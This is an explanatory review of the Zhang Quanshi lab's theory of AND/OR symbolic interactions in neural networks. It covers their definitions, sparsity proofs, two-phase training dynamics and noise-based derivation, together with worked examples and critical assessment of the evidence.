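# The Zhang Quanshi lab's theory of how neural networks learn symbolic interactions

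## What is a symbolic interaction in a neural network?

A symbolic interaction is a unit for describing how a deep neural network processes a particular input. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built a theory around this idea, in more than 30 papers by 2024. The group writes the network's output on an input as a sum of numerical effects, each belonging to a set of input parts, such as three patches of a photo that make up a dog's snout or four words that form an idiom. The group studies which effects a network learns at each stage of training, and when it starts to overfit a given sample by learning patterns that hold in the training data but fail on new data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* that networks first lose complicated effects and then learn progressively more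 complicated ones. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived that pattern from a model of noise in the network's parameters in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*.

### From scores to effects

The definitions start from a single number, the network score v(x). For a classifier, the group usually defines v(x) as the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that answer. For a language model, the answer is the next word or word fragment.

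The experimenter then divides the input into n parts (image patches, words, regions of a 3D shape) and masks some of them, replacing each with a neutral baseline value, often the average of that part over many samples. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) overwrote blocks of an early feature map in image networks, swapped word embeddings for a baseline embedding in language models, and moved the masked points of a 3D shape to its centre. A different baseline gives different scores and so different effects.

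Write v(T) for the score when only the parts in the set T remain unmasked, and |T| for the number of parts in T. The AND interaction of a set S is

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S, including the empty one.

The alternating signs subtract the effects of smaller sets, so the remaining effect appears only when every part in S is present. The group's usual example is the sentence "it is raining cats and dogs", in which the words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" jointly push the score towards "heavy rain". Masking any of the four removes that push. The formula comes from game theory, where it is called the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi's 1963 work on how players in a coalition share a payoff. The order of an interaction is the number of parts in its set, four in the example above, and the group uses it as the measure of complexity.

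Suppose an input has two parts, and the score is 0 with both masked, 1 with only part 1 present, 1 with only part 2 present, and 5 with both present. The effect of part 1 alone is 1 − 0 = 1, and the effect of part 2 alone is the same. The effect of the pair, which is what the parts contribute jointly, is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. These three effects add up to the full score, 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

Now change the last score, so that the four are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Either part is enough and the second adds nothing, as when a film review contains both "boring" and "disappointing". The AND formula gives 1, 1 and −1, which is three effects for one simple rule. The group therefore added a second kind, the OR interaction, which appears when at least one part in S is present:

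I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N \ T), again over every subset T of S,

where N \ T means all the parts except those in T. For the scores 0, 1, 1, 1 this gives a single OR effect of 1 for the pair and zero for each part alone.

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang, 2023) proposes a way to divide each masked score between AND and OR effects. It splits the score into v_and(T) = 0.5·v(T) + γ_T and v_or(T) = 0.5·v(T) − γ_T, then applies the AND formula to the first component and the OR formula to the second. An optimiser picks the numbers γ_T that minimise the sum of the absolute values of all effects. In the second example, this sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the all-AND description and 1 for the OR description, so the method uses the OR description. The method also lets each score shift by up to 2% of the difference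 between the unmasked and fully masked scores, because small disturbances in the scores can greatly distort high-order effects.

The minimum need not be unique, as the first example shows. An OR effect of 1 for the pair plus an AND effect of 4 for the pair also reproduces the scores 0, 1, 1 and 5. The absolute values of these two effects sum to 5, the same total as for the effects 1, 1 and 3, so the minimisation does not determine whether the network has two effects or three.

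Computing effects of all orders requires a score for every combination of masked and unmasked parts, and each score takes a separate run of the network. Ten parts require 2^10 = 1,024 runs, and twenty require over a million. Researchers therefore select about ten patches or words, however large the input. In their image experiments, Zhang, Ren and Lou always left everything outside the ten selected blocks unmasked.

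### An identity and a theorem

The score v(S) equals v(∅), the score with everything masked, plus the AND effects of all non-empty subsets of S and the OR effects of all sets that overlap S. This holds for each of the 2^n ways to mask the input. The group calls this universal matching and lists it among the properties that make the explanation faithful.

An exact match between the effects and the network's scores provides no evidence about the network, because any set of scores would produce one. The AND formula turns 2^n scores into 2^n effects and can be inverted, so the effects contain the same information as the scores. With n = 10, for example, AND effects computed from a table of 1,024 random numbers would also match the table exactly. Including OR effects gives about twice as many unknowns as scores, which makes an exact match even easier.

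The substantive claim is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible effects are large. The group calls an effect salient when its absolute value exceeds a threshold τ. Papers set τ differently, for instance at 5% of the largest effect or at 3% of the average gap between unmasked and fully masked scores. If a few dozen salient effects nearly reproduce all 1,024 scores, that sparsity is a property of the network, because arbitrary scores would not allow it.

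*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) proves that AND effects must be sparse under three conditions. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all masked samples with exactly m unmasked parts.

1. No interaction above some order M has any effect: I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.
2. On average, showing more of the input never lowers the score: ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
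3. The average score does not collapse under masking: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p. With p = 1, half the parts must give at least half the average gain; with p = 2, a quarter of it.

These conditions limit the net sum of all effects of a given order k. Positive and negative effects can cancel in that sum, so the proof divides by η, the share of the total absolute strength that remains after cancellation. Each salient effect contributes at least τ to the total absolute strength, so the number of salient effects of order k is at most on the order of n^(p+δ) / (τ·|η|), where δ is a correction term. For large n, this is far below the number of possible sets unless the cancellation is nearly complete. Later papers from the group omit η and state the bound as a power of n, divided by τ, which hides its dependence on cancellation.

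Measured values of the exponent differ between papers. Ren, Gao and colleagues found p between about 0.9 and 1.5 in three language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues put the exponent of the bound at 0.9 to 1.2, and the NeurIPS paper that derives the training pattern gives 1.9 to 2.2. Some of the gap may come from δ, since the first range covers p alone. The difference isn't small. With ten parts, n^0.9 is about 8 and n^2.2 is about 158, before dividing by the threshold.

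In the sparsity paper, Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, using ten words from each sentence as the parts. On average, they found between 29 and 51 salient effects out of a possible 1,024, while their upper bound was between 184 and 293. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of sentences. The theorem doesn't cover the rest, but they also had fairly few salient effects (43 to 80 on average), so the conditions seem sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

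The first condition assumes part of the conclusion. Ren and colleagues defend it by arguing that an effect requiring, say, 100 parts at once would be an overfitted pattern that a well-trained network rarely learns. But the wider theory is about when networks do learn complicated, overfitted patterns. The smaller M is, the more the condition assumes. In the comparison of counts with bounds, M was 9 for ten parts, which rules out only one of the 1,024 sets. With M = 5, the condition would rule out 386. The group's 2026 paper on fine-tuning language models, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, still lists the condition.

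Zhang, Ren and Lou dropped it in August 2026. They still required the average score to rise as more parts appear, and added a smoothness condition that its second difference, the change in the gain from one extra part to the next, stay below a constant divided by n. They obtained their limit on the number of salient effects partly by computation, using 10,000 sampled sequences of average scores for each setting. The limit still contains a cancellation share that they measured and did not derive. That share exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of language-model samples and 86.9% of image-network samples. Across image networks, a point-cloud network and language models of up to about 14 billion parameters, the average number of salient effects ranged from 10 to 79, depending on the model. The 100 largest effects reproduced the scores on all masked samples with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit.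 They acknowledge that the extraction searches for sparse solutions, but no search could fit arbitrary scores that well with 100 effects.

Some functions are not sparse in this sense. Ren and colleagues list random noise in the output, periodic functions, and tasks that depend on every part at once, such as judging whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. An OR over many parts also needs many AND effects. If any one of ten blue patches is enough to recognise sky, the rule expands into 1,023 of them. Allowing OR interactions avoids this expansion, but in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) the group acknowledged that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR effects used together. The NeurIPS paper argues that the proof carries over, because swapping "masked" and "present" turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction. The swap works in the formula,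 but the proof's conditions would then have to hold for the swapped scores, and for each component of the split separately.

Sparsity also depends on the vocabulary of the description. In the Fourier basis, an alternative vocabulary, each coefficient tracks whether an odd or even number of parts in a set is present. The odd-or-even task is about as simple as possible in this basis, but *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) shows that a single AND of d parts needs 2^d non-zero coefficients. Real networks are fairly sparse in this basis too. *ProxySPEX* (2025), by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues at Berkeley, needed only about 200 Fourier coefficients to summarise a model's masked outputs, on inputs that included film reviews of 256 to 512 words. *SPEX* (2025) gives the formula for converting such coefficients into AND effects. The Berkeley result is good independent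 evidence that masked outputs have a simple structure, but it also makes it harder to argue that ANDs and ORs are the units the network itself works in.

### Are the effects the network's own inference patterns?

The group often makes the stronger claim. Its papers call salient interactions "primitive inference patterns", and Huiqi Deng, who co-authored several of the papers, presented interactions as elementary inference patterns in her 2025 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*.

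Critics outside the lab have attacked the general approach of explaining a network after it is trained. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that inaccurate explanations of this kind do harm in high-stakes decisions, and in 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called the approach a false hope for medicine. In the NeurIPS paper, Ren and colleagues respond to both and accept their central point, that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. They reply that interactions, besides matching the outputs well, are sparse, recur across samples of the same category, and usually push the score in the same direction when they recur.

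The most specific doubts come from the lab itself. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, wrote that there was no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts, then offered tests of sparsity, recurrence and consistency as evidence that they do. A year later, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, called universal matching "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness and showed how much the AND/OR split can matter. They ran the extraction twice on the same sentence and language model, BERT, changing only the starting values of γ, and the two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by 21%. This is the two-part ambiguity from earlier at full scale, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to claim that the network uses a particular interaction.

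Chen and colleagues responded by looking for interactions shared by several networks trained on the same task, reasoning that these are more likely to be real. Because the method searches for shared effects, it produces some of the sharing it finds. Recurrence across samples is easier to interpret. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photos of faces, Zhang, Ren and Lou found that a list of 100 common interactions covered 83% of the salient ones in a typical image. For motorbikes in a 3D dataset, the figure was 69%.

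None of these tests examines the network's internal workings, however. The formulas take only masked scores as input, so two networks with the same 1,024 scores and the same split have the same interactions, even if they compute those scores differently. Agreement between networks shows that they behave alike when parts of the input are masked. Butler and colleagues describe the same limit in their own method, which shows which combinations of inputs matter but leaves how the model computes with them to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal components. Zhang, Ren and Lou suggest that interactions may be a more fundamental level of description than individual neurons, because interactions carry over between models and individual neurons don't. But they concede in the same paper that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network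 has learned, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

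## How do simple and complex interactions change during training?

Extracting interactions requires only masked scores, so researchers can repeat it on copies of a network saved at different points in training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*. They trained image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet and three sizes of VGG) on handwritten digits, small photos, pictures of birds and a reduced version of ImageNet. They also trained two small BERT language models on film-review sentences, and DGCNN, a network for 3D shapes, on the ShapeNet collection. Each network trained for 512 epochs, or passes through the training data, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps.

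For most images, the lab divided an early feature map into an 8 × 8 grid and picked ten blocks at random from the central 6 × 6 region. For text they picked ten word fragments, and for 3D shapes ten of 30 clusters of points. To measure the strength of each order, they added up the positive effects of all its salient interactions and, separately, the negative ones. An order with many possible sets can therefore have a large total even when each effect is small. Ten parts form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, and the lab uses this difference to explain the starting state.

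### The two phases

A randomly initialized network has most of its interaction strength in the middle orders and little in the lowest and highest. The group calls this distribution spindle-shaped and treats its interactions as noise unrelated to the task. In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions weaken and low-order ones strengthen, until almost only low-order interactions remain. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order. Zhang and colleagues found this sequence in every network they tested, and some networks ended up with many middle- and high-order interactions.

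In the NeurIPS paper, Ren and colleagues found the same result using mostly the same architectures and datasets, plus some more text datasets. They trained most networks for 256 epochs and averaged the interactions over 50 test samples. The same group ran both studies (the two papers share two authors), and they didn't report error bars for the repeat.

The curves in the NeurIPS paper show relative strength. Ren and colleagues divided the strength of each order by the average over all orders, because a network's scores grow so much during training that raw values from different epochs are hard to compare. As a result, a curve can fall even when the effect it measures is growing. Suppose there were only two orders, and the strength of the simple one rose from 10 to 40 while the complex one rose from 5 to 10. The complex order's share would fall from 33% to 20% even though its strength had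 doubled. The threshold for salience is also relative. It scales with the gap between unmasked and fully masked scores, so an effect of constant size can stop counting as salient as that gap widens.

These curves alone therefore can't show whether the first phase removes complex interactions or only makes them small relative to others. The May study defines strength without the division, so it is better evidence for an absolute decline.

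The split between AND and OR effects also makes the strength at each order uncertain. In the earlier two-part example with scores 0, 1, 1 and 5, one description puts a strength of 2 at order 1 and 3 at order 2, while another with the same total strength puts all 5 at order 2. The instability that Chen and colleagues found in BERT suggests that this may also matter in real networks. Averaging over many samples probably reduces the uncertainty.

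### Is the second phase the start of overfitting?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two phases are linked to the loss gap (test loss minus training loss), which they report stays small during the first phase and widens in the second. But they defined the end of the first phase as the epoch at which the gap began to grow, so the match in timing partly follows from the definition. Elsewhere they write that the gap widens shortly after the second phase begins, which doesn't quite fit that definition.

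In most of the networks, only the lowest-order interactions were left shortly before the gap between the two losses opened, and the orders rose afterwards, so the networks were at their simplest at about the time the gap appeared. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so it is a real finding. It is not a strong one, though, because both the gap and the orders mostly rise after the early epochs, and two rising curves will roughly line up even if they are unrelated. A better test would define the boundary from the interactions alone, for example as the epoch with the lowest average order, and check across many networks whether it predicts when the gap opens.

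The design of Ren and colleagues' experiments also favours the alignment. They gave random labels to 1% of the training images in two of their datasets and 5% in the bird dataset to make overfitting more pronounced. A network can fit such labels only by memorising the images, so some of the late learning in those runs was bound to be overfitting.

A network can still be improving as the gap widens, since the gap grows whenever training loss falls faster than test loss. Zhang and colleagues report that test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, and both papers state that networks learn useful and overfitted features at the same time. The group's later *Technical Report* (2025) describes test loss falling and then levelling off as the newly learned interactions generalise less and less well. The second phase therefore marks, at most, the point where overfitted patterns begin to appear among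 the useful ones.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a developer could track the interactions on each training sample, treat a rise in high-order ones as a sign of overfitting, and then remove the sample or stop training early. This would work only if high order is itself a reliable sign that an interaction won't carry over to new data.

### Do complex interactions generalise worse?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, which considers only AND interactions. For each set of parts, they averaged the effect over a category's training samples and, separately, over its test samples. They compared the two lists of averages using Jaccard similarity, which is the sum of the smaller value in each pair divided by the sum of the larger value in each pair, with positive and negative effects kept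 separate. If two sets have average effects of 2 and 1 in training and 1 and 1 in testing, the similarity is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or about 0.67.

Similarity was usually lower for higher-order interactions, in small networks trained on census records and TV news and in three image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues found the same decline when they considered AND and OR effects together, in four combinations of network and image dataset.

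Noise, as well as overfitting, could cause this decline. An AND effect of order k combines 2^k scores, so small disturbances in the scores accumulate at high orders. This noise would make the average effects match poorly even between two random halves of the training set, where there is no difference between training and test data to explain the mismatch. Comparing two such halves would show how much of the decline is due to noise.

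Zhou and colleagues measured this sensitivity. When they added random noise to the input, the variance of an interaction's effect grew roughly exponentially with its order. When they made small adversarial changes to the input, computed to mislead the network, salient interactions of higher order were more likely to switch sign. Neither experiment tests whether fragile interactions do worse on new data, though that is plausible.

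Experiments with wrong labels link high-order interactions to overfitting more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained three architectures on digits and small photos with up to 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained on more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions and learned their low-order interactions later.

Within each network, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 mislabelled samples with 100 original ones. The networks used much higher orders on the mislabelled samples. To create these samples, the researchers had first trained a network, picked the training samples it was least confident about, and changed each label to the category the network ranked second. These images were already unusual before they were mislabelled, so the higher orders may partly reflect ambiguous images. A fairer comparison would use equally ambiguous images with correct labels. The number of changed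 labels is also unclear. The main text gives 0.17% of the training samples, but the appendix describes 100 per category, which for ten categories would be 1.7% of the digits and 2% of the small photos.

Taken at face value, the wrong-label experiments show that memorising produces complex interactions. The monitoring proposal needs the converse, that complex interactions indicate memorising, and this doesn't hold in general. As an illustration, take a rule that gives a score of 1 if a string of three bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Let the input be three ones, and let masking turn a one into a zero. The scores with zero, one, two and three bits present are then 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the AND effects are:

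- order 1: 1 − 0 = 1
- order 2: 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2
- order 3: 1 − (0 + 0 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 4

The largest single effect is at the highest order, yet a network that learned this rule would be right on every possible string. Simple interactions can also fail to generalize. If every training photo of a horse has the same watermark in one corner, a network can learn a first-order effect that is useless on photos without it.

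The order of a network's interactions can rise during training simply because the network is learning a complicated correct answer, as happened in one of Zhou and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a small network on all 1,024 combinations of ten on/off inputs, with a single AND of some of those inputs as the target. When the target had low order, the network usually learned it directly. When the target had high order, the network first learned a mixture of wrong low-order effects, then moved to higher orders and gradually removed the wrong effects. Zhou and colleagues took this detour as a reason why complex interactions generalise poorly. But the training data contained every possible input, so the rise in order could not have been overfitting.

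Order also depends on how the researcher divides the input. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a person can recognise a small ball and a large ball in an image about equally easily, but the large ball covers more pixels and so needs a higher-order interaction. The link between order and generalisation is best read as a regularity in the tasks the group tested, not as a law. A high-order interaction on one sample is weak evidence that the network has overfitted to that sample.

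### Following individual interactions

In *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tracked individual interactions to see whether a network keeps the ones it learns. The total strength of interactions at each order doesn't show this, because two networks could have the same totals throughout training even if one built on its early interactions and the other constantly replaced them.

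Interactions between patches or words can differ completely from one epoch to the next, which makes them hard to follow during training. The lab therefore changed its definition of an input part. It collected the activity of a layer about halfway through the network at many epochs, then used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which that activity varied most. These ten components served as the parts at every epoch. Keeping only these components changed accuracy little in most of the networks the lab checked, and the largest drop was from 95% to 90%.

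For each sample, the researchers selected the 100 interactions with the highest peak strength during training and sorted them into five groups. "Reliable" interactions grow throughout training. "Withdrawn" ones grow from near zero and then shrink. "Forgotten" ones are present at the start and fade. "Betraying" ones switch sign, going from supporting the right answer to opposing it, or the reverse. "Fluctuating" ones oscillate around zero. The table gives the average number in each group.

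| Network and data | Reliable | Withdrawn | Forgotten | Betraying | Fluctuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, digits (MNIST) | 44.2 | 21.4 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-20, digits (MNIST) | 49.6 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| VGG-11, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 28.4 | 26.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-20, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 33.4 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 4.0 | 39.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 16.2 |
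| Convolutional network, film reviews (SST-2) | 33.6 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 38.8 |

In every network, fewer than half of the interactions were reliable, and on Tiny ImageNet only 4 in 100 were. The two-phase account, in which the network sheds its initial noise, implies that some interactions will be forgotten. It doesn't cover withdrawn interactions, which the network learned during training and later dropped, but these outnumbered the forgotten ones in all six cases. The networks learned with a good deal of trial and error, which the curves of total strength don't show.

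High-order interactions were usually withdrawn or fluctuating, which fits the group's view that complex interactions are unstable. But in this study, an interaction's order is the number of hidden-layer components it involves, and one component can combine information from the whole image. Even an order-2 interaction may therefore be very complex when described in terms of image patches, so these results don't directly test the two-phase pattern.

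### Evidence from outside the group

Researchers using methods without masking have also found that networks learn simple structure first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained an image classifier on artificial copies of CIFAR-10. The crudest copy preserved only the average image of each class and the covariance, which measures how pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on this copy was as accurate on real test images as one trained on the real data, so the network was using little beyond averages and pairwise relations at that stage. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with a more realistic copy and about 2,000 with the most realistic one.

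In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose and colleagues tested whether networks learn simple statistics first. They edited images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another class, and networks early in training classified the edited images as the other class. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reported the same order of learning in networks that generate images by removing noise.

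This work supports the order of learning in the second phase. It provides little evidence about the first phase, because none of these experiments measures the random middle-order effects of an untrained network. The reason for the learning order is also open to dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that are frequent in the data rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns tend to be simple.

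The closest parallel to the group's work is a study of language learning, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024). They built artificial versions of a Wikipedia text collection that kept only the relations among a limited number of words at a time. They trained a BERT-like model on the real text and tested it on each version. Until about epoch 20, its test losses were similar on all the versions. After about epoch 60, the loss stopped improving on the versions with only low-order relations but kept falling on those with high-order relations.

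Rende and colleagues use "interaction" in a different sense from Zhang's group. They measured relations among words across a whole body of text, whereas Zhang's group measures effects on a network's score for one input. Rende and colleagues still found the same rise from simple to complex, and in this case the complex relations that the model learned late improved its predictions on text it had not trained on.

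## Why should simple interactions come first, and does the theory predict when complex ones follow?

### The untrained network

Zhang and colleagues model an untrained network by assuming that every interaction effect is an independent draw from the same Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, with mean zero. If its standard deviation is s, the positive part of a draw averages s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, whatever the interaction's order. The expected strength of all positive effects of order k is that constant times the number of sets with k parts, which is the binomial coefficient C(n, k). With ten parts, the counts for orders one to ten are 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1. These counts form the spindle. (The paper prints a slightly different constant, apparently by mistake, but this changes only the spindle's height.)

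The group's later derivation assumes instead that the variance of the noise doubles with each part added to a set. For the untrained network, this would make the strength of order k proportional to C(10, k) · 2^(k/2). The distribution would still be a spindle, but a lopsided one, with its peak at order six instead of order five and order nine 16 times as strong as order one instead of equal to it. The two assumptions can't both hold for the same network, and neither is likely to be exact. Masking one more patch often changes a random network's score only a little, so the scores of similar masked samples are correlated, which tends to weaken high-order effects.

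### Learning as a regression

The derivation in the NeurIPS paper is mainly about the second phase. It covers AND interactions, and Ren and colleagues extend it to OR interactions by swapping "masked" and "present". They first write the score of a masked sample, in which only the parts in S remain, as a weighted sum:

v(S) = Σ w_T · J_T(S), summed over all sets T.

Here w_T is the effect of the set T, and J_T is its trigger, which is 1 if every part of T is unmasked and 0 otherwise. For general inputs, they define the trigger through a Taylor expansion of the network around the fully masked input, then prove that it is always 0 or 1 on masked samples. This step restates universal matching in new notation, so it holds for any network.

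They then treat learning as a regression. Let w* be the converged interactions and y_S the finished network's score on each masked sample. The weights during training should minimise

L(w) = the average over all S of (y_S − Σ w_T · J_T(S))².

The regression greatly simplifies real training. A real network trains on many unmasked samples with labels, while the regression uses all 2^n masked versions of one sample, with the finished network's scores as targets. Ren and colleagues justify this by noting that different networks trained for the same task usually learn similar interactions, which can therefore serve as a fixed target. They acknowledge that w* probably contains overfitted patterns.

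So far the minimum is w*, which doesn't change over time. Ren and colleagues introduce change through noise. They view training as gradually reducing noise in the parameters, and each intermediate state as the best solution at the current noise level. In support, they cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a small subset of a network's parameters, trained alone from its original starting values, can match the performance of the whole network. This support is loose, because the hypothesis is about which parameters are needed, not how noise falls during training.

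Noise affects complex interactions more. If each score has independent noise of variance σ², the noise in an AND effect of order k has variance 2^k · σ². This is 2σ² for a single part, 4σ² for a pair and 1,024σ² for a set of ten.

The group had used this idea in two earlier papers. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Tend to Ignore Complex and Sensitive Concepts* (2023), Qihan Ren and co-authors studied networks whose parameters are random, and argued that such networks avoid complex interactions because these are less stable under noise. *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts of Different Complexities* (2023), by Dongrui Liu and co-authors, used similar reasoning to explain why networks learn simple interactions more easily. The NeurIPS derivation takes its regression set-up from both papers and cites their experiments as evidence that the variance grows exponentially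 with order.

Ren and colleagues put this noise on the triggers. Each J_T becomes J_T + ε_T, where the ε_T are independent with mean zero and variance 2^|T| · σ². Averaging the squared error over the noise gives

L̃(w) = L(w) + σ² · Σ 2^|T| · w_T².

The extra term is a penalty on large effects, as in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The penalty on an effect of a given size doubles with each part added to its set. The weights that minimise the total are

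ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w*,

where J is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each masked sample and a column for each set, and c lists the variances 2^|T| · σ².

### A two-part example

Suppose an input has two parts, and the converged effects are 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. The finished network's scores are then 0 with both parts masked, 1 with either part alone and 3 with both. Let a be the predicted effect of the empty set, b that of each single part and p that of the pair. At σ² = 0.25, the formula reduces to three equations:

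- 5a + 4b + p = 5
- 2a + 5b + p = 4
- a + 2b + 5p = 3

The solution is a = 0.51, b = 0.54 and p = 0.28, so the pair is only about half as strong as a single part, although the two end up equally strong. The table shows what happens as the noise falls.

| Noise level σ² | Empty set | Each single part | Pair | Ratio of row norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 2.42 |
| 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1.70 |
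| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The general result is about the quantity in the last column. Each predicted effect is one row of the matrix (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ diag(c))⁻¹JᵀJ multiplied by w*, the vector of converged effects. The row's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how strongly the predicted effect depends on the converged effects. If the converged effects were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the norm would be the standard deviation of the predicted effect. The ratio in the table is the norm for a single part divided by the norm for the pair.

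The formula also predicts that single-part effects can grow for a while and then disappear as the noise falls. Suppose that the finished network has only a pair effect, with a strength of 1, and no single-part effects. At σ² = 0.25, the formula gives 0.15 for each single part and 0.13 for the pair. At σ² = 0.025, it gives 0.22 and 0.46, and at zero noise it gives 0 and 1. The single-part effects appear because they approximate the pair and are less sensitive to noise. This matches the detour that Zhou and colleagues saw when they trained a small network on a single high-order AND, and it could explain some of the "withdrawn" interactions in the later tracking study. The match supports the theory, since nobody designed the formula to produce this pattern.

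### What is proved and what is assumed

Ren and colleagues prove the formula for ŵ. They also prove that all sets of the same order have the same row norm, and that the formula returns w* when the noise is zero. One step in the appendix relies on the false claim that the product of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the product of its diagonal entries. J is still invertible, because it is triangular with ones on its diagonal when the sets are listed by size.

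The central claim, Proposition 1, is that the row norm of a lower-order set is always larger than that of a higher-order set, and that the ratio between them shrinks steadily as σ² falls. The appendix contains no proof. Instead, Ren and colleagues computed the ratio between neighbouring orders for 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 parts, and it fell with σ² every time. It is easy to show for any number of parts that the ratio is 1 at zero noise and approaches √10, or about 3.16, as the noise grows without limit. The proposition is probably true, but the evidence for it between those two extremes is numerical.

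The √10 combines two sources of the advantage of simple interactions. The doubling of the noise variance contributes a factor of 2, and the difference in how often each trigger is on contributes √(5/2), or about 1.58. A single part is present in half of all masked samples, while a given set of five is present in one of 32. Simple interactions would therefore have an advantage even if the noise were equal on every trigger. *Position* similarly suggests that networks may favour frequent patterns over simple ones, but the frequencies here come from the masked samples in the regression, which the network doesn't train on.

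The theory's second phase depends on an assumption about the noise. The paper's lemma defines the noise on a trigger as the noise on the effect divided by w_T, so its variance should be 2^|T| · σ² / w_T². Ren and colleagues drop the division and fix the variance at 2^|T| · σ². If the division is kept, w_T² cancels out of the penalty, which becomes a constant. The best weights are then w* at every noise level, and the theory no longer predicts a second phase.

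The result therefore requires noise that grows with the strength of an interaction. This may well be realistic for noise in the parameters, since disturbing them could change a strong effect more than a weak one. But the lemma assumes noise of a fixed size in the scores, and doesn't establish that the noise grows this way. Treating the noise terms as independent is also a simplification, because overlapping sets share many scores and therefore the noise in them.

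Ren and colleagues call their result a mathematical proof of the two-phase dynamics in the paper's abstract, and a proof "under certain assumptions" in their conference slides. The second description is more accurate, but it still overstates what they show about the first phase. They explain that phase only in words, saying that training pushes the initial random interactions towards the solution for large noise, which is mostly low-order. They give no equation for the path or the speed. They also don't explain why the network should reach that solution before the noise falls much, or why it should then stay at the best solution throughout the second phase.

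### Does the formula match real networks?

Ren and colleagues tested the formula against the nine networks in which they had observed the two phases. For each test sample, they took the salient interactions of the fully trained network as w*, calculated ŵ, and added up its strength at each order, as they did for the real network. They plotted the two distributions early, midway and late in the second phase. The curves matched well, though the researchers don't give a numerical measure of the fit. The main comparison combines AND and OR effects, and the appendix repeats it for AND effects alone.

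The researchers chose σ² separately at each point in training to get the closest match. The formula also starts from the finished network, so it must reproduce the final distribution once the noise reaches zero. The comparison therefore tests only whether the distributions in between lie on the path that the formula traces from low orders to the final state. A single adjustable number can't fit every possible ten-point curve, so a good match is some evidence for the theory.

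The paper doesn't compare the formula with a simpler alternative, so it is hard to know how much the formula's fit to the real curves supports the noise model. A simpler formula could multiply each converged effect of order k by a^k and fit the single number a at each epoch. If that matched the curves equally well, the data would support gradual growth from low to high orders but not the noise model used to explain it.

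The falling values of σ² aren't strong evidence either. In this formula, less noise generally means a larger share for higher orders, so the fitted σ² will nearly always fall as a network's interactions become more complex. Measuring the noise independently would be more convincing. A researcher could perturb the parameters at each epoch by an amount set in advance, or compare several training runs at the same epoch, and check whether the result follows the fitted σ².

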